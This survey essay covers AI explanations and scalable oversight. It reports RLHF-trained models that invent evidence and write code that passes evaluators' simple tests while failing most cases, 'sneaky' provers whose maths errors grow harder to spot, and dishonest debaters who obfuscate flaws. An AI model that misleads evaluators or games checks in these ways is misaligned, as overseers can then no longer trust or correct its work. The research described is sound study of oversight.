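Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, tested whether one model's reasoning leads other models to the same answer. They used five open reasoning models and 100 medical calculations. They removed any explicit statement of the answer from one model's reasoning, then gave that reasoning to the other models in place of their own. Sharing reasoning raised agreement between the models from 25% to as much as 66%.

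Some of that agreement was on the same wrong answer. GPT-OSS-20B got 43% of the calculations right with its own reasoning, but 24% with reasoning from a much smaller model, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B. The small model improved from 14% to 26% when it used GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning.

Written reasoning can therefore determine an answer, whether right or wrong. This makes it more plausible that a model's own reasoning influences its answer, but doesn't prove that it did in a given case. A student could guess an answer and then copy out a textbook solution that leads every reader to the same answer, even though the solution played no part in the guess.

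Training a model to give better answers also made its reasoning more persuasive to other models. After Pal and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model on these calculations, agreement among models given its reasoning rose from 11% to 39%, but those models' average accuracy hardly changed, going from 30% to 29%.

### Is a useful explanation enough?

Herrewijnen and colleagues think researchers should also judge self-explanations by whether they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They say usefulness should complement faithfulness, not replace it, because it isn't safe to act on an unfaithful explanation. Yet they suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate rather than as faithful accounts of how the model reasoned. For example, a doctor could ask a model for the evidence for and against several diagnoses and then decide between them.

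It is hard to hold both positions in every case, because a good argument, such as the one for leaving A out of the bag, can be safe to act on regardless of how the model produced it. But a loan applicant who suspects that a model refused them because of their age needs to know what the model relied on. A convincing argument about their income would make that harder to find out if it played no part in the refusal.

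## Do explanations help people catch a wrong decision?

Suppose a courier has a bag that holds 10 kg and three items to choose from. Item A weighs 6 kg and is worth 10, while B and C each weigh 5 kg and are worth 7. A program advises packing A, which is wrong because B and C fit together and are worth 14. If the program explains, correctly, that A has the highest value per kilogram, the courier will probably be more inclined to accept the advice. An explanation that lists the value of every load that fits would let the courier see the mistake at once.

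Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the advice. Their main example is a maze. If an AI system reports that the maze has a way out, a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the route, the person can trace it in seconds. (A route that runs through a wall shows only that the explanation is wrong, since another route may exist.)

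Success here means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Even a poor adviser can help if people can tell when it is right. For example, a person who is right 80% of the time might have an adviser that is right only 10% of the time but whose advice can be checked perfectly. The person can accept the correct advice and solve the remaining cases alone, which raises their accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

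Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier studies of people working with an AI. In 24 of them, they judged that the explanations did not let people verify the AI's answer, usually because they only showed which words or factors had influenced the AI. In 21 of those cases, the person and the AI together did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. They did in the other three, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In all five cases where the explanations did allow verification, including mazes and trivia questions, the person and the AI together outperformed both. However, Fok and Weld sorted the studies when the results were already known, and another reader might have sorted them differently. For example, they counted written reasons as checkable for trivia questions but not for logic questions.

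Verifying that an option is the best is harder than verifying that it works. Fok and Weld suggest that drawing the shortest path to each of three exits would help a user verify which is nearest, but drawing the path to only one would not. They did not test this, and it assumes the user can trust that each path is the shortest to its exit. Similarly, if a courier asks "why not leave A out?" and the program finds nothing better, the courier has to trust its search.

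### More agreement, right or wrong

In many early experiments, explanations made people more accurate, but in most of them the AI was far better at the task than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. With the AI's help and explanations, people reached 75%. They would have done better by agreeing with the AI every time, so the explanations may have helped simply by making people agree more often.

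Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed this problem in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a logic question. After screening, each version had about 100 participants.

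On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw the highlighted words scored 88%. No kind of explanation did significantly better than showing just the AI's answer and confidence in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

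The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw its explanation were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most people found those reviews easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned from the AI's obvious mistakes to rely on it less.

They also tried giving an argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate. Someone who learns that the advice is doubtful still has to find the right answer. Even so, on the logic questions, 63% of participants found the AI's help useful with these explanations, compared with 45% with confidence alone. This is a reason to be careful with studies that only ask people to rate explanations, such as the one with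 the minibus dispatchers.

The AI in this experiment was a small text classifier, and a current language model could write much better reasons than a few highlighted words. But the researchers also tested explanations written by people, and those didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

Pointing out possible mistakes seems to work better than defending an answer. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found flaws in summaries much more often when a language model suggested what might be wrong. That fits Fok and Weld's claim, because a critique gives the reader something specific to check in the original text.

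### An accurate explanation that hid race

People may also have to decide whether to trust a whole system. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) studied this in *How do I fool you?* with a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. They first asked 47 law students which facts such a model should and should not use. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often chose previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

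Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. They fitted three surrogates to it and asked 41 of the students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model's own rules or one of the surrogates.

| What the students saw | Fidelity to the model | Would deploy the model |
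| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and both court-record facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with only the two court-record facts | 98.2% | 88% |

With about ten students in each group, the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is very large. The surrogates could leave out race and gender because other facts in the data correlate with them. Rudin made the reverse point about COMPAS, that a surrogate can use race when the original model does not. The students received a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw no mention of race or gender trusted the model anyway.

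The students couldn't change a defendant's race and run the model again, which would have exposed the problem. Another six students could explore different explanations, for instance by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that people do better when they can ask their own questions.

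### Misreading a model's reasoning

A language model's written reasoning looks easier to check than a surrogate, because the reader can follow it sentence by sentence. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in such reasoning matter. They took reasoning by two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, on 15 school maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence changed in meaning, it depended on the deleted one.

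Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. Each question showed four earlier sentences and asked which one had this effect. Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and nobody scored above 48%. Taking more time did not help, and neither did experience with AI. The most popular answer was right for only 40% of the questions. People did better on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (38%) than on Qwen3-32B's (21%).

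In one problem, James runs 60-metre sprints. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the earlier sentence that mattered to it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The question also gave the distance, so the model still had it after the sentence that first mentions it was deleted. Most readers would probably look for that sentence. Deleting one thing at a time misses the influence of anything that has a duplicate, just as removing item B changes nothing when the bag's owner has an identical item D.

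The study shows that people can't reliably tell how one sentence led to another. It doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong step, because both models solved all 15 problems. A reader can check that three sprints of 60 metres make 180 metres without knowing why the model wrote that.

### When approval is the goal

Lakkaraju and Bastani designed some of their surrogates to win the students' trust. Ordinary training can also push a language model towards winning people's trust, without anyone intending it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people approve of, or that a second model predicts they would approve of.

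Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small open models, one to answer questions about long texts and one to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and the argument for it, or ten minutes to judge a program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers and faulty programs.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Before training | After training |
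| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | Predicted approval, based on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted approval, based on chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the models were hardly more accurate. In the first reading experiment, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two options.

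Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory. After training, they were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

The programming results are more worrying for Fok and Weld's argument, because the evaluators could verify the answers by running each program on their own tests. But people tended to write only a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues used the two simplest ones as a stand-in for human approval in training. The model learned to write programs that passed such tests but were otherwise wrong. It also wrote more tangled code, which made evaluators rely even more on their tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set.

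A check can therefore lose its value when a system has been trained to pass it. If a courier always weighs the bag but never looks for a better load, training a program for the courier's approval does not penalise it for packing A.

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded answers for being correct, the resulting models misled people far less often, so the problem was mainly what the training rewarded. The models were small by today's standards, and people with more time might have caught more errors. But Pal and colleagues found a similar effect between language models in 2026: training made a model's reasoning more persuasive to other models without making those models more accurate. Misleading answers of this kind may also be hard to detect automatically. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had almost perfectly detected bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did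 little better than guessing on their own model.

### Checking part of a long argument

If the full reason is too long to read, a program can sometimes check a certificate instead. If the checker works, the user knows that the claim is true as stated, but the result applies to the real problem only if the claim describes that problem correctly. This method suits the claim that no load is worth more than 14, but not the claim that a program does what a client wanted, because nobody can state that fully in mathematics.

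A person can also check a random sample of the steps. If 100 steps in a 1,000-step argument are wrong, someone who checks 50 has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one error. If only one step is wrong, the chance is 5%. Sampling can therefore show that errors are rare, which is enough if the conclusion would still hold despite a few errors. An average of 1,000 measurements might still hold, but a branch-by-branch proof that a load is the best would not, because the better load could be in the one branch that the program wrongly abandoned.

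### Two systems that argue

A critic who knows where the error is can direct someone checking a decision straight to it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. One system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person decides which one won. The systems break each disputed claim into smaller ones and continue the debate on just one of those. If every claim splits in two, 20 such choices are enough to reach any one of a million basic steps.

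*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI system writes a large change to some software and another objects that a certain function gives the wrong result. They end up disagreeing about which version of a library the company uses, which a person can look up without reading the rest of the code.

The original proposal included a proof that, with a debate of the right form, a judge with limited computing power can settle questions far too hard to answer alone. But the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and so can always find the flaw in a false argument.

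A real debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the flaw. For example, a quick test can show that a 600-digit number is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose the number is the product of two large primes, and a dishonest debater insists that it is prime. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no factor between 2 and X, and none between X and the square root of the 600-digit number. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows this but can't say which one without finding the factor, which could take longer than the age of the universe.

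In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater builds a long argument containing an error that neither side can locate. Elizabeth Barnes, Christiano and their co-workers found this problem in 2020, when they had people debate physics questions. The judge can't reject every such argument, because a dishonest debater could then defeat a long, correct argument by claiming that it must contain a mistake somewhere.

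One solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge, but the written argument may be much longer than the computation the AI used. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, it can be too long for the AI to produce.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change who has to find the flaw. Their version has a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob:

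1. Alice makes a claim and divides it into smaller ones.
2. Bob gives each of the smaller claims a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one and states whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until they reach one that a person can judge.

If Alice argues that the 600-digit number is prime, Bob can give each of her two claims a probability of 50%. She can't show that he is wrong without knowing which half contains the factor. She doesn't know, so she can only guess, and she gains nothing on average.

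Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, using not much more computing power than she does. They also prove that an honest Alice can beat any Bob if she can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. If every correct argument she can find is unstable, she loses even though she is right. Suppose her conclusion needs 1,000 independent claims to be true, and Bob gives each a 99.9% probability. The probability that they are all true is then only 37%. A branch-by-branch proof that a load is optimal is unstable in this way, although a program can check it without any debate.

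These results assume that people judge the final claims correctly and that training produces debaters who play close to their best strategies. They also cover only questions where whichever answer is true has a proof that isn't too long, which excludes the packing problems that probably have no short proof of optimality. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

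*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) reviews experiments in which people judged debates, and reports mixed results. In one, debate did not help judges who had little time. In another, it worked better than a single adviser who was honest only half the time. In a third, language models trained purely to be persuasive helped judges reach the right answer. This third result seems to contradict Wen and colleagues, but in a debate the judge also hears from an equally persuasive opponent. Most of these experiments used questions about a story, and the debaters could support their claims with verified quotations, so the judges had something to check.

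### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner and colleagues tried to train a language model to write solutions that are easy to check, a property they call legibility. They used a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, on school maths problems with known answers. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The verifier then trained on the new solutions, and the process repeated.

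Kirchner and colleagues tested whether training a prover with a verifier also helps people judge its solutions. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution and collected almost 16,000 judgements. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. OpenAI, where the work took place, reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimised ones. After the helpful prover had trained with a verifier for several rounds, people judged its solutions about as accurately as the original model's. It solved more problems than the original model but fewer than the prover trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

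The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot as training went on. One solution from late in training works out how much paint is needed for 1,150 square feet if a gallon covers 400. It divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 and rounds up to 4 gallons. The correct result is 2.875, so 3 gallons are enough. People seemed to get worse at catching such errors, but the evidence is a ten-person pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues say may be flawed.

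Ideally, this game would produce a verifier that accepts every solution from the helpful prover and that no sneaky prover can fool. Kirchner and colleagues could show only that the verifiers became harder to fool. The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but failed at a ten-thousandth and when the two were equal. Different settings might have fixed these failures. If not, the failure at a ten-thousandth is a bad sign for people who need to check systems far more capable than they are.

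*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes training one model, the solver, only to get the right answer, and having a second model, the translator, rewrite the solution in a form that a weaker system can check. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested something similar, partly because training a model's own reasoning to look good could teach it to hide its intentions. A translated solution can let a reader confirm that the answer is right, but it doesn't necessarily show how the solver found it. The reader may therefore learn very little about whether the solver will get the next problem right.
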